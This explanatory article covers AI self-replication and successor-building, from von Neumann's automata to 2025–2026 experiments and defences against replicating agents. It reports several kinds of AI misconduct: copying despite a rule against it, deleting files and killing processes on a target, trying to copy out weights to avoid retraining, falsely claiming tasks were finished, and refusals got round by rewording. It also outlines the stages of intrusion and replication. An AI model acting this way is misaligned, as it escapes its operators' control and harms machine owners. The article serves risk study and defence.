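# AI systems that copy themselves and build other AIs, and the prospect of war between them

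## What it means for AI systems to copy themselves, build other AIs and fight

An AI system is software, and software can copy files, start other programs and write new ones. An AI system that does these things well enough can therefore produce more AI systems, either by copying itself or by helping to design new ones. Both have begun to happen. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model broke into three deliberately weak test servers, one after another, and set up a working copy of itself on each. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) points out that language models also write some of the code and data used to train other language models.

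If AI systems copied themselves and built other AIs on a large enough scale, the world would contain a great many of them, with different owners or none, and perhaps with different goals. Predicting whether they would fight one another requires understanding conflict as much as computing. Research on machines that reproduce goes back to the 1940s, and a separate literature covers why parties go to war even when they have a lot to lose.

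### The parts of an AI agent

In AI, a model is a program that takes in text, images or sound and produces a response. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that models are usually built from layers of small processing units, with a number, called a weight, for the strength of each connection between them. During training, an algorithm runs the model on examples and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. After training, the weights stay fixed and determine how the model responds.

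The weights are numbers stored in ordinary files. The first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the files costs almost nothing by comparison, which is a large part of why copying matters.

A model on its own answers one prompt and stops, with no memory between calls, according to *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent is a model plus a harness, the software that turns the model's single answers into sustained work. The harness sends the model its instructions, carries out the actions the model requests (such as running a command or opening a web page), returns the result and repeats the cycle until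 a stopping rule applies. Some engineers use "harness" only for this loop and call the instructions and tool descriptions "scaffolding". The makers of products such as Claude Code use "harness" for all of it, which is simpler.

An instance is one running copy of a model. Thousands of instances can run at once from the same weights, and stopping one does not affect the weights, much as ending a performance does not affect the musical score. Instances with identical weights can still differ considerably, because each has its own instructions and its own record of what has happened so far.

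### Three ways for an AI to produce an AI

AI agents routinely start other agents. Hugging Face defines a sub-agent as an agent that another agent calls to handle part of a job; it reasons independently, returns a result, and can call further sub-agents. The sub-agent normally runs on computers the same operator already controls, and the operator can switch it off.

Self-replication is more demanding. The AI system sets up a working copy of itself on another machine, where the copy can do the same. Air and colleagues identify three parts that have to move to the new machine, which are the weights, the harness and the prompt (the text of the instructions). Weights alone are an inert file, a model without a harness answers once and stops, and an agent without a prompt has nothing to do. The original agent also has to gain access to the new machine before the transfer and get the model running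 there afterwards. A copy that runs from its own weights no longer needs the original, so stopping the spread requires finding and disabling every copy.

Building a successor means helping to design or train a new AI system whose weights differ from the builder's and whose abilities and goals may differ too. The help can range from writing a few routines that prepare training data to running the whole project. In distillation, a common technique, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", as Bengio and colleagues explain.

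Some real cases fit these categories badly. Outsiders can use Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 only through their developers' servers, so in the tests by Air and colleagues the models could not reach their own weights. The experimenters instead gave them the weights of a different model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, to install. This produced a working AI on a new machine, but it was neither a copy of the agent that installed it nor a successor in any useful sense. Hintze trained a blank model on samples from a parent model, hoping to reproduce the parent. The child had its own weights and only part of the parent's knowledge, so it meets the definition of a successor even though it was meant to be a copy.

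Copying or building AI systems is recursive when the new system can repeat the process. Cars can't make more cars, so their number grows only as fast as the factory runs. If each new AI system can produce others, each addition can increase the rate of growth. Air and colleagues count a replication as successful once the copy answers requests, and they test separately whether that copy can break into another server and install a copy there. For successors, the equivalent test is whether the new system can do useful work on building the next one.

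### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of self-reproducing machines long before anyone could try to build one. His 1949 lectures, which Arthur Burks edited after von Neumann's death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), start from two conflicting intuitions. Living things produce others like themselves, and over evolutionary time they have produced more complex ones. Yet a machine tool is more complicated than anything it makes, and a machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of the other plus rules for assembling it, so each generation of machines should be simpler than its parent. A machine that builds a copy of itself raises a further problem, since a full description of the machine would apparently have to include the description, and so on without end.

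Von Neumann imagined a machine with three components, floating in a large container among an unlimited supply of loose parts of a dozen or so kinds. The constructor, A, builds any machine X from the loose parts by following a coded description, φ(X), which it uses up in the process. The copier, B, turns one copy of φ(X) into two. The controller, C, runs B and then A, attaches the remaining description to the new machine and releases them together.

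Now let X be the machine A + B + C itself. The process starts with

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C).

The copier makes two descriptions. The constructor uses one of them to build a new A + B + C, and the controller attaches the other. The result is a new machine with its own description, able to do the same again. (The parent has by now lost its description. Burks notes that a copier that makes three descriptions solves this, and the process then ends with two complete machines.)

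This avoids an endless regress because φ describes only A, B and C. It does not have to contain a description of itself, since the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. The machine reads φ to build the offspring's body and copies φ so that the offspring has its own description. The argument is not circular either, because von Neumann specified all three components for an arbitrary X before putting the machine itself in X's place.

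An AI agent that copies itself has counterparts for all of these parts.

| Von Neumann's scheme | Job | Counterpart in an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Description, φ | Specifies the machine | The files that hold the weights, harness and prompt |
| Copier, B | Duplicates the description without interpreting it | An ordinary file-transfer program |
| Constructor, A | Turns the description into a machine | The software that loads the weights onto chips and runs the model |
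| Controller, C | Runs the others in the right order | The running agent, which issues the commands |
| Loose parts | Raw material | Computers, electricity and a network |

The match is closest for the description, because the transfer program copies the weights without interpreting them and the loading software then runs them as a model. Hintze observes that a language model cannot normally read its own weights, but an agent with access to a file system can copy the file that holds them. An agent can therefore replicate without understanding how it works. It needs the skills of a system administrator, and it also needs to be able to break into the other machine if that machine belongs to someone else. Building a successor takes the skills of an AI researcher.

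The constructor is a looser match. Von Neumann's machine carries its constructor within it, while an AI agent installs loading software that other people wrote, on hardware that other people made. One could object that this is hardly self-replication. Hintze replies that no known organism would pass so strict a test; a virus, for example, relies on its host for nearly all the machinery of reproduction. But von Neumann gave the objection some support when he warned that anyone who picks parts that are too large and too capable has defined the problem away, since a working computer with an operating system is a very capable part. The objection is serious for a theory of life, but it matters much less for working out how many AI systems there could be, because the world already contains the computers. Such a replicator can spread only to machines that can run it.

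Von Neumann added a further component, D, which can be any other machine. If the description covers A + B + C + D, each generation builds D as well as a copy of the reproducing parts. For an AI agent, D is everything the files equip a copy to do besides copying. A random error in the description of A, B or C usually leaves the next generation unable to reproduce. An error in the description of D produces a line of machines that still reproduce but carry an altered D. Similarly, an error in the copying instructions of an agent's prompt ends the line, but if the rest of the prompt is garbled, every descendant may work from the garbled version.

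### Machines that design better machines

Von Neumann believed that there was a critical level of complexity below which machines can build only machines simpler than themselves. Above it, machines could do more than reproduce at the same level, and the process could become "explosive", with each machine producing others of greater ability. He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts, but admitted that nobody yet knew how to measure complexity.

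The statistician I. J. Good made the best-known argument for the explosive case in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

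Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, spells out the step that Good left implicit. A machine that is better than humans at designing machines can produce one more intelligent than the best that humans could design. If humans designed the first machine, it can therefore design one more intelligent than itself. The argument assumes that intelligence can be compared across systems, which Chalmers grants a critic might deny, and it doesn't show how large each step would be or how long it would take. Chalmers also mentions an earlier idea from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, a "population explosion" of artificial AI researchers. This idea connects copying with successor-building, since a system that is good at AI research and easy to copy can provide more researchers to build its successors.

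### Capability and propensity

Good's sequence continues only if each machine does what it can do. Chalmers says that a capacity leads to action when there is enough motivation and the circumstances are favourable, and that either can be missing. Air and colleagues similarly distinguish a system's capability to replicate itself, meaning whether it can succeed if it tries, from its propensity, meaning whether it tends to try.

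Their experiments measure capability, because they instructed the agents to replicate and left refusals out of the success rates. For one model, this meant setting aside 77 of 124 runs. A high score is therefore no evidence that a model would copy itself unprompted, but that is not especially reassuring, because a person can prompt it to. A company might have an agent install copies of itself across the company's data centre, and a criminal might release one as a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine. Copying that no person or organisation has authorised or controls is called rogue replication, after a threat model that the evaluation group METR set out in 2024.

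The same distinction between ability and tendency applies to fighting. An AI system may be able to wreck another's computers but have no tendency to do so, or it may tend to try but lack the ability.

### What counts as a war between AI systems

A costly conflict is an outcome that every party likes less than another outcome they could have reached. A war between AI systems is a costly conflict that they fight by force or sabotage, for instance by deleting the other side's weights, seizing its computers or corrupting the data it relies on. Two AI systems that bid for the same computing contract are merely competing, and they are at war only once one of them starts disabling the other's servers.

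Taken strictly, the definition excludes a case in which one AI system values another's destruction more than anything a settlement could offer, because no alternative exists that both would prefer. Most people would still call the resulting conflict a war, and bystanders would suffer just as much. But it would need a different remedy, since the two systems could not reach a deal.

A war between AI systems is different from a war between humans who use AI weapons. When two states fight with drones that choose their own targets, the states are the parties to the war. They decide what it is for, and it ends when they make peace. A war between AIs and humanity is also different, and could happen without any AI system attacking another. AI systems could also fight each other over computers or energy while people were bystanders or casualties. Chalmers's list of the dangers of an intelligence explosion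 includes "an arms race of warring machines" and the end of the human race as separate items.

Some conflicts are hard to classify, and the useful test is who decides to start the fighting and who could decide to stop it. Suppose two companies each put an AI agent in charge of their computing supply, and the agents gradually start sabotaging each other although neither company wanted a fight. Each agent works for people, but this belongs with wars between AI systems because the agents made the decisions that led to the conflict.

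### From multiplication to conflict

More AI systems do not automatically mean more fighting. The number of possible conflicts depends on how many separate parties the systems form. Ten parties form 45 pairs that might fight, and a thousand form about half a million. But a thousand instances that share weights, instructions and a purpose may behave more like one party.

Whether AI systems have reason to fight each other depends on how alike they are, and in what respect. Two copies with the goal "cure this disease" want the same thing, but two copies with the goal "keep yourself running" may compete for the same computer, because each is trying to preserve itself. Successors have different weights from the start, which leaves more room for disagreement.

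The risk of war also depends on what powers AI systems have. Systems that cannot harm one another cannot go to war, however much they disagree, and new technologies could make attack much easier than defence, or much harder. Finally, the risk depends on what deals the systems can strike. Fighting uses up resources the two sides could have divided, so AI systems with clashing goals still have a reason to settle, provided each can check the other's claims about its strength and trust it to keep the bargain. Human governments often fail at this. AI systems might do better, because a program can in principle show its code to another program. They might also do worse, because a copy can rewrite its instructions as soon as a deal is made.

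## How an AI system copies itself onto another machine

To copy itself, an AI agent needs a computer, which usually belongs to somebody, whereas von Neumann's hypothetical self-copying machine floated among parts it could freely use. Researchers have tested whether agents can get hold of a computer and set up a working copy there. They first scored the necessary skills separately and later tested the whole sequence.

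### The stages of a copy

The agent first gets access to another computer. It may rent one, use one that its operator has given it, or break into someone else's. Then it copies its files there. The harness and the prompt are small, but the weights of a capable model are large. Those of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, are about 119 gigabytes, according to Air and colleagues. (Qwen models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the weights.) Next the agent installs the software that loads the weights onto the machine's chips, and starts the model and the harness. It tests the new copy by sending it a question and checking that an answer comes back. Finally it gives the copy its original instructions, so that the copy can repeat the process on another machine.

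An AI system can hardly copy itself without moving the file. The alternative is to train a new model on the original's output, which Hintze judged technically and economically infeasible for large models for now.

A model copies itself only if every stage succeeds. If there were five stages and each worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence would work about a third of the time. A model can therefore do well on the separate skills and still usually fail to produce a copy.

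### Scoring the skills one at a time

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, began by testing the skills needed for replication separately. Its *RepliBench* (2025) has 20 families of tasks, which AISI derived by working out which abilities a replicating agent would need. The tasks cover four domains: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy on new machines, and persistence, which means keeping access to those machines and staying out of human control for long periods. Where possible, the tasks used simulated payment services and cloud providers instead of real ones.

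The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 when AISI counted only the hardest variants. These are pass@10 scores, which count a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. This measure is generous, because a model that solves a task only 7% of the time has about an even chance of solving it at least once in ten tries, and an agent on a stranger's computer may not get ten tries.

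Models were good at navigating cloud providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency. They failed completely at an identity check that required a selfie and a matching photo of a fake ID. They also struggled to set up copies that would keep running and to get weights past realistic protections. Some scores may be too low, because some models reported finishing tasks they had not begun, or noticed the simulation and refused to continue. *RepliBench* concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

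If a model cannot do all the tasks in AISI's benchmark, it probably cannot replicate in the wild, though the benchmark was not designed to show that a model that succeeds on all of them can. The inference from failure holds only if the skills tested are necessary for replication, and that depends on the route an agent takes. An identity check stops an agent that needs a bank account, but an agent that breaks into a computer doesn't need an account. An agent whose weights are already public doesn't have to steal them.

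AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) shows that success rates on 11 of the 20 evaluations rose from less than 5% for the best model of early 2023 to more than 60% for two models by summer 2025. The models were still better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing copies and keeping them running, and AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

### Copying to a machine that is already open

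In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested every step except the break-in. They put 32 models in the same simple harness and told each system to replicate itself. They supplied login details for a service that would allocate a container, a sealed-off part of a server that behaves like a separate computer. They gave no procedure and deliberately left some required software off the list of things to install. An attempt counted as a success only if both the model and the harness ended up running in the new container and answered a greeting.

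Eleven of the 32 systems copied themselves onto another machine at least once in ten attempts, and the best succeeded seven times. A model with only about 14 billion weights, small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded three times. The team chose open-weight models because a copy of a closed model's harness would still depend on the developer's servers and stop working if the developer turned them off.

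The logs show that the systems usually started with a vague plan and filled it in by trial and error as they explored their own files. One, built on a model from the French company Mistral, did not know how to start its own model server. It guessed where the right program was, read the file at that location to find out why the guess was wrong, and searched until it found the right one. In harder variants, a Qwen system shut down other programs that were using the network connections it needed and deleted files on the target to make room for itself, although the instruction to replicate mentioned neither action.

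*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) compares this study with RepliBench, finds that their results point in opposite directions, and rates the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative". The results conflict less than the rating suggests. Getting a login and getting the weights were two of the difficult parts of RepliBench, but Pan and colleagues supplied the login and left the weights unprotected, so a system could easily pass their test and fail RepliBench. The review also covers models only up to mid-2025 and does not assess later experiments in which agents also had to break into the other machine.

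### Adding the break-in

Air and colleagues at the AI safety group Palisade Research published those experiments in May 2026. Each basic run used two containers, one for the agent and one for a target running a small web application with a single planted weakness. In the prompt, the researchers identified the target and instructed the agent to get in, find login details, and install a working model and harness there, but they did not describe the weakness. The results against the first target were as follows.

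| Model running the agent | Weights it installed | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
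| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

Only the Qwen results show self-replication, because the Claude and GPT models could not access their own weights. Air and colleagues ran these closed models to estimate what open-weight models will be able to do once they catch up. The samples are small, so 12 successes in 36 attempts are compatible with a true rate of about 20% to 50%.

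Leaving out refusals raises the success rates of some models considerably. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time and succeeded in 15% of all 82 runs. The Qwen models refused inconsistently, and describing the same task differently could get past the refusals. Anyone who holds a model's weights can also train the refusals away. For a determined person with an open-weight model, the success rate that excludes refusals is probably the better guide.

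The success rate rose from 6% with Claude Opus 4 to 81% with Opus 4.6 because the newer model was better at moving a very large file to an unfamiliar machine and getting it to run. Hacking ability doesn't explain the rise, since Opus 4 already gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs. It moved the weights across in only 8 of them, though, and got an answer from the copied model in 2. Opus 4.5 also gained control every time, and got an answer in 6 of 37 runs. Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 of 36 runs and got an answer in 29.

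Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gained control in 30 of the 47 runs in which it did not refuse, but it started the sub-agent that was supposed to do the copying in only 15, and 9 of those succeeded. Air and colleagues attribute most failures after the sub-agent started to slow transfers or to the agent running out of space in its context window. It seems a better harness could reduce both problems.

### Copies that make copies

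To test whether a copy could repeat the process, Air and colleagues saved the state of a machine on which Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had installed itself, and had the copy attack a second target with a different weakness. They then did the same with a third. Excluding refusals, the success rate was 19% on the first target, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. If each copy had only one try, about one chain in a thousand would get through all three, but a copy that fails can usually try again. Every copy had exactly the same weights as the original, so the decline in success rate does not mean that the model was degrading.

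The team also ran a chain outside containers, on rented machines in four countries. They gave one prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada and did not intervene again. The agent broke into a machine in the United States, installed itself there, and passed the prompt on to its copy. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the next copy did the same to one in India. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The team then ended the run, though the last copy was working and could have continued.

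This was the first demonstration of an AI system breaking into machines and copying its own weights from one to the next. It was a single successful run, so it gives no success rate. The agents also did not have to find their targets, because the experimenters had set up each machine so that the name in the prompt led to the next target. More recently, Anthropic found that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish in simplified tests that left out some security steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026).

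### Whether the targets were too easy

Two security specialists found the result less impressive than the headlines suggested. Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive cybersecurity, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" in remarks quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He expected much less alarming results on a company network with even moderate monitoring, and added that malware has copied itself between machines for decades. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence said in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that the agents carried out a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks.

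Air and colleagues concede most of this. Each target had one easy weakness and none of the usual defences, and stored login details where real web applications rarely keep them. They reply that the new part of their work is what happens after the break-in, and that AI hacking is improving anyway. The stage counts support the first point. But they also show that Claude Opus 4 gained control of the target every time, which supports the critics, because such a test cannot show how any later model would do against a defended target. Finding out may be hard. Uuk and colleagues observe that truly realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to run responsibly. For example, it would be irresponsible to release a self-replicating agent onto the internet to see how far it gets.

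Live Science also stresses that the researchers told the models to replicate and gave them the tools to do it. Watkins considers criminals using AI agents a more realistic near-term worry than a model that spreads on its own.

O'Reilly also objects to the size of the transfers, because he expects defenders to notice 100 gigabytes moving through a company's network after every break-in. Air and colleagues agree that defenders could detect this in principle, but give several reasons why they might not. The agents moved their files and set up their copies in different ways, so there is no single pattern to look for. Large transfers are routine wherever people work with AI models. Each copy also took only 30 to 60 minutes, while the median company takes 10 days to detect an intrusion.

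The last comparison is weaker than it looks, because the 10-day figure covers intrusions in general, and few of them involve moving 119 gigabytes. Defenders of an ordinary office network would probably notice a transfer that large much sooner. But such a network is also a poor place to run a copy, because a model of this kind needs a machine with powerful AI chips. Organisations that own these machines tend to move large model files all the time, so large transfers, the defenders' best signal, are least useful as a warning in the places where a copy could run.

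In some successful runs, the agent did not transfer the weights between machines. Without being prompted to, it worked out that the Qwen weights were available on Hugging Face and downloaded them from there. Such a download looks like any developer's. This works only for models whose weights are public. A leading closed model would first have to get its weights out of its developer's servers and then find hardware able to run them. Watkins considers this currently infeasible for a model as large as Anthropic's Mythos. Air and colleagues also count both steps as extra barriers, but expect these barriers to fall as smaller models improve.

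### Copying that nobody asked for

All these experiments tested whether agents can copy themselves when told to. To study propensity, researchers have to leave out the instruction and see whether the agent copies itself anyway. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, did this by giving agents a realistic job in which copying was useful but never mentioned. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 21 models and two situations, with ten runs of each.

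In both situations the agent ran as a service on a cluster, a group of computers managed by Kubernetes, standard software for running many copies of a program. In the first situation, the agent had to keep its own workload at a healthy level, and the experimenters simulated a surge in requests. The natural response is to add copies of the service, and most models did. Claude Sonnet 4 added exactly two in every run, which was enough. Qwen-2.5-72B added more than necessary in all ten runs, an average of between six and seven copies. Some smaller models never added any.

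In the second situation, the agent's "primary mission" was to keep the service available while an outside process kept shutting down copies of it to free up resources. The lasting solution was to set up a separate installation that the process did not touch. The order of the models was almost the reverse of that in the first situation. Claude Sonnet 4 made more copies than necessary in nine runs out of ten, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged nine copies a run, and Qwen-2.5-72B never made more than necessary. The updated *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes one agent that raised its number of copies to 11 and then, as the process kept removing them, created a backup the process could not reach. Qwen-2.5-72B just kept resetting the count to nine.

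Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the models show a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication under pressure, but their figures support a narrower claim. Human administrators routinely use the same command to add copies on a cluster, and these agents had permission to use it. For the closed models, the copies contained only the agent software and its settings, not the model weights. The agents' job was to keep a service running, and making more copies of it was an obvious way to do that, so an agent that cared about its own survival would have behaved much like one that was merely diligent.

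One variation comes closer to telling the two apart. The experimenters repeated the first situation with four of the models, adding a rule against using the cluster's resources. OpenAI's o4-mini went from copying itself in nine runs to two, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from ten to none. Qwen3-32B (without its reasoning mode) still copied itself in nine runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 in all ten, although the paper's discussion describes the Claude models as having stopped. When the experimenters also warned that failure would lead to shutdown and replacement, only o4-mini copied itself more often, in three runs instead of two. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that survival pressure can override a constraint, but the change is far too small to show that the threat mattered. The disregard for the rule, which was present before any mention of shutdown, is better evidence of a problem.

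Zhang and colleagues defend their simple scenarios by comparing them to crash tests, which are also artificial but still useful. They accept that large companies restrict what an agent can do on a cluster, but point out that many individual developers give agents direct control with no such limits. This is a fair point, and the most likely form of unrequested copying may well be an agent with too many permissions using up its owner's computers while trying to do its job.

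Pan and colleagues gave a Qwen system a file announcing that a new version would replace it, and told it to keep the system running through the upgrade. In the trial they report, it copied itself to another server. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and others, who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given the opportunity, it tried to copy its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. Uuk and colleagues caution that role-play could explain such behaviour, and note that related behaviour in Greenblatt's experiment became much rarer when the researchers left out the explicit information about retraining. At the end of 2025, AISI reported no evidence yet of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

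## How fast copies could multiply and what limits them

Whether a few copies turn into a large population depends on how quickly they make new copies, how quickly people remove them, and how many machines can run them. A standard model from ecology combines the three:

dN/dt = (b − d)N(1 − N/K).

In a simple model, each working copy makes b new copies a day on average, and defenders remove copies at a rate of d per copy per day. While the number of copies is far below the maximum that the available machines can support, it grows or shrinks exponentially. If b is larger than d, the number doubles every 0.69/(b − d) days (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). Growth slows to a stop as the number approaches the maximum.

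If a copy makes b new copies a day and lasts 1/d days on average, it makes an average of b/d copies in its lifetime. Suppose each copy makes a new one every two days, but defenders remove it after one day on average. Then b is 0.5, d is 1, and each copy makes an average of half a copy before defenders remove it. A hundred copies would make about 50 more, those would make about 25, and the population would die out after about 200 copies in total, including the first hundred. If defenders took ten days instead, each copy would make an average of five, and the population would double about every 1.7 days.

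Defenders have by far their best chance while there are few copies, because they may happen to find the first one before it reproduces. In the random version of the model, a line that starts from one copy dies out with probability d/b, which is 20% in the ten-day example. With ten copies at the start, the chance that all their lines die out is about one in ten million.

### Palisade's simulator

Palisade Research, where Air and colleagues ran their replication experiments, also built a public simulator that extrapolates from the results. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that the simulator projected 13,000 copies of Claude Opus within 12 hours. Starting from one copy, that is between 13 and 14 doublings, or one about every 53 minutes.

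The simulator uses the copying times and success rates from the experiments and assumes an unlimited supply of targets. Palisade presents the simulation as an upper limit. Another 12 hours at the same pace would produce 169 million copies. Opus was installing Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which Air and colleagues ran on two H100s, a type of data-centre chip made by Nvidia. At two chips each, the copies would need 338 million H100s, far more than Nvidia has ever made.

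Slow removal would barely affect growth this fast. When the population doubles every 53 minutes, each copy makes about 19 more a day, while a ten-day wait for detection gives a removal rate d of only 0.1 a day. Finding targets is a much tighter limit. Air and colleagues expect the main bottleneck outside the laboratory to be finding servers that have suitable chips and that an agent can reach and break into. If each copy took a day to find a target, the population would double about every 17 hours, even with plenty of targets left.

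The Opus figure may also be too high because the copies were Qwen models, which replicated much less reliably than Opus 4.6. If the simulator gives every copy Opus's success rate, it models a population that nobody has tested.

### Replication on cheap household devices

K would be much larger if copies could run on ordinary household electronics. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, two researchers at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, investigated this possibility in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They considered devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes, which are cheap, online and often badly secured. They tested separately whether such devices could run a capable model, whether a small model could set itself up on unfamiliar hardware, and whether an agent could spread across a network.

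In the first test, the researchers ran Gemma4-26B-A4B, a Google model with 26 billion weights, on 15 TV boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the model, so they put two layers on each box and had each box pass its results to the next, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) describes. This works because a language model does its calculations one layer after another. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed a 1,000-token answer takes 43 minutes, and an agent may need many such answers to finish a task.

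In the second test, Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware, including Macs, a gaming PC and one of Google's own AI chips. Its success rate improved when each attempt could leave notes for the next. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* gives a rise from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation, while Volny.centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* gives the improved rates as 61% to 84%. A rise from 45% to 84% nearly doubles b, because the agent wastes fewer attempts. Natural selection can also act on notes that help copies spread.

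The third test used eight Android devices emulated in software on Google's cloud. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, reached all eight in four of five runs and seven in the other. Zhou and Freeman had made access trivial by leaving a debugging port open on every device with no password, and they call the result an upper bound on real-world success.

GLM-5.2 also did not copy itself. It has 744 billion weights and takes up more than a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server and installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on each device, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. No model that can do the whole job is yet small enough to run on the devices.

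Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2's ability at this task by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and that small replicators may be possible soon after. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, said he would have guessed the summer of 2027, but that Anthropic may know more about the frontier of research. The forecast is about ability in a test where access was left open, so a small model that reached it would still have to break into real devices.

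### What a hijacked fleet would amount to

Zhou and Freeman illustrate the possible scale with Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) that infected more than two million machines, mostly Android TV boxes. At 15 boxes per copy, a botnet that size could hold about 133,000 copies of the Gemma model. Their combined computing power would be at most that of about 40 H100s, according to Volny.centrum.cz.

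Forty H100s are not much computing power. At the cloud prices that Air and colleagues quote, $5 to $8 an hour for a pair, anyone could rent them for $100 to $160 an hour. A hijacked fleet is attractive because it is hard to switch off. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that AI might be able to hijack "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet within a year. The TV-box experiments support a much more modest worry. They did not demonstrate getting into data centres, which a more powerful replicator would have to do.

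Splitting a model across devices also makes each copy fragile. An agent has to capture 15 boxes to gain one copy, and the copy stops if any of them goes offline. If each box had a 5% chance of going offline on a given day, all 15 would stay online through the day only 46% of the time. The agent could keep spare boxes, but then the same number of boxes would hold fewer copies. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied internet worms since the early 2000s, told Engadget that "self-replicating" is "somewhat of a misnomer" here, partly because of this splitting.

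Such copies would also spread slowly. Volny.centrum.cz gives setup times of 28 to 51 hours for the smaller model and 71 to 150 hours for the larger. If every attempt worked and nothing else took any time, the population would take between 19 hours and a little over four days to double. Zhou and Freeman themselves estimate that doubling would take days.

### Quarantine and other defences

Slow growth gives defenders time to raise d. Internet providers can, for example, spot unusual traffic from infected homes and quarantine those homes by cutting them off from the rest of the network. Zhou and Freeman point to Mirai, a botnet of routers and cameras that knocked much of the American internet offline in 2016. According to NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*, quarantine cleared 92% of Mirai infections in 14 days, compared with 74% when nobody notified the customers.

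If removal goes on at a steady rate, clearing 74% in 14 days without quarantine means a d of about 0.10 a day, and clearing 92% with quarantine means about 0.18. A replicator that needs 150 hours per copy has a b of 0.16, so it would grow without quarantine but die out under it. One that needs only 28 hours has a b of 0.86 and would still produce nearly five offspring per copy under quarantine, so quarantine alone would not stop it. These values of b are on the high side because they leave out failed attempts and the time spent finding and entering devices. But Mirai may be a poor guide to how easily people could remove a replicator that adapts.

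Police and technology companies usually prefer to attack a botnet's control servers. Google recently dismantled the servers behind a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android TV boxes, as ChannelNews' *Google-Certified Android TV Boxes Hit By Malware As AI Worm Threat Emerges* reports. The malware is still on the boxes and can reinstall itself, but its controllers can no longer direct it. A replicator that carries its own model doesn't need a control server, so this method would not work against it.

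Defenders can also shrink K by fixing the weakness that a worm depends on. This works well against a conventional worm such as WannaCry, which spread through vulnerabilities its makers had chosen in advance. In 2026, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built an experimental worm that runs open-weight models on the machines it infects and works out a different attack for each target, so fixing one weakness removes only some of its targets. Broader measures, such as the British rules against default passwords on connected devices, still help.

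Bailey doubts that this adaptability is entirely new. Mirai already infected many kinds of devices, but people had to rework it for each new type of chip. AI could automate that work, which would make attacks cheaper, though Bailey doesn't think Anthropic demonstrated this convincingly.

### Copies that pay for their own computers
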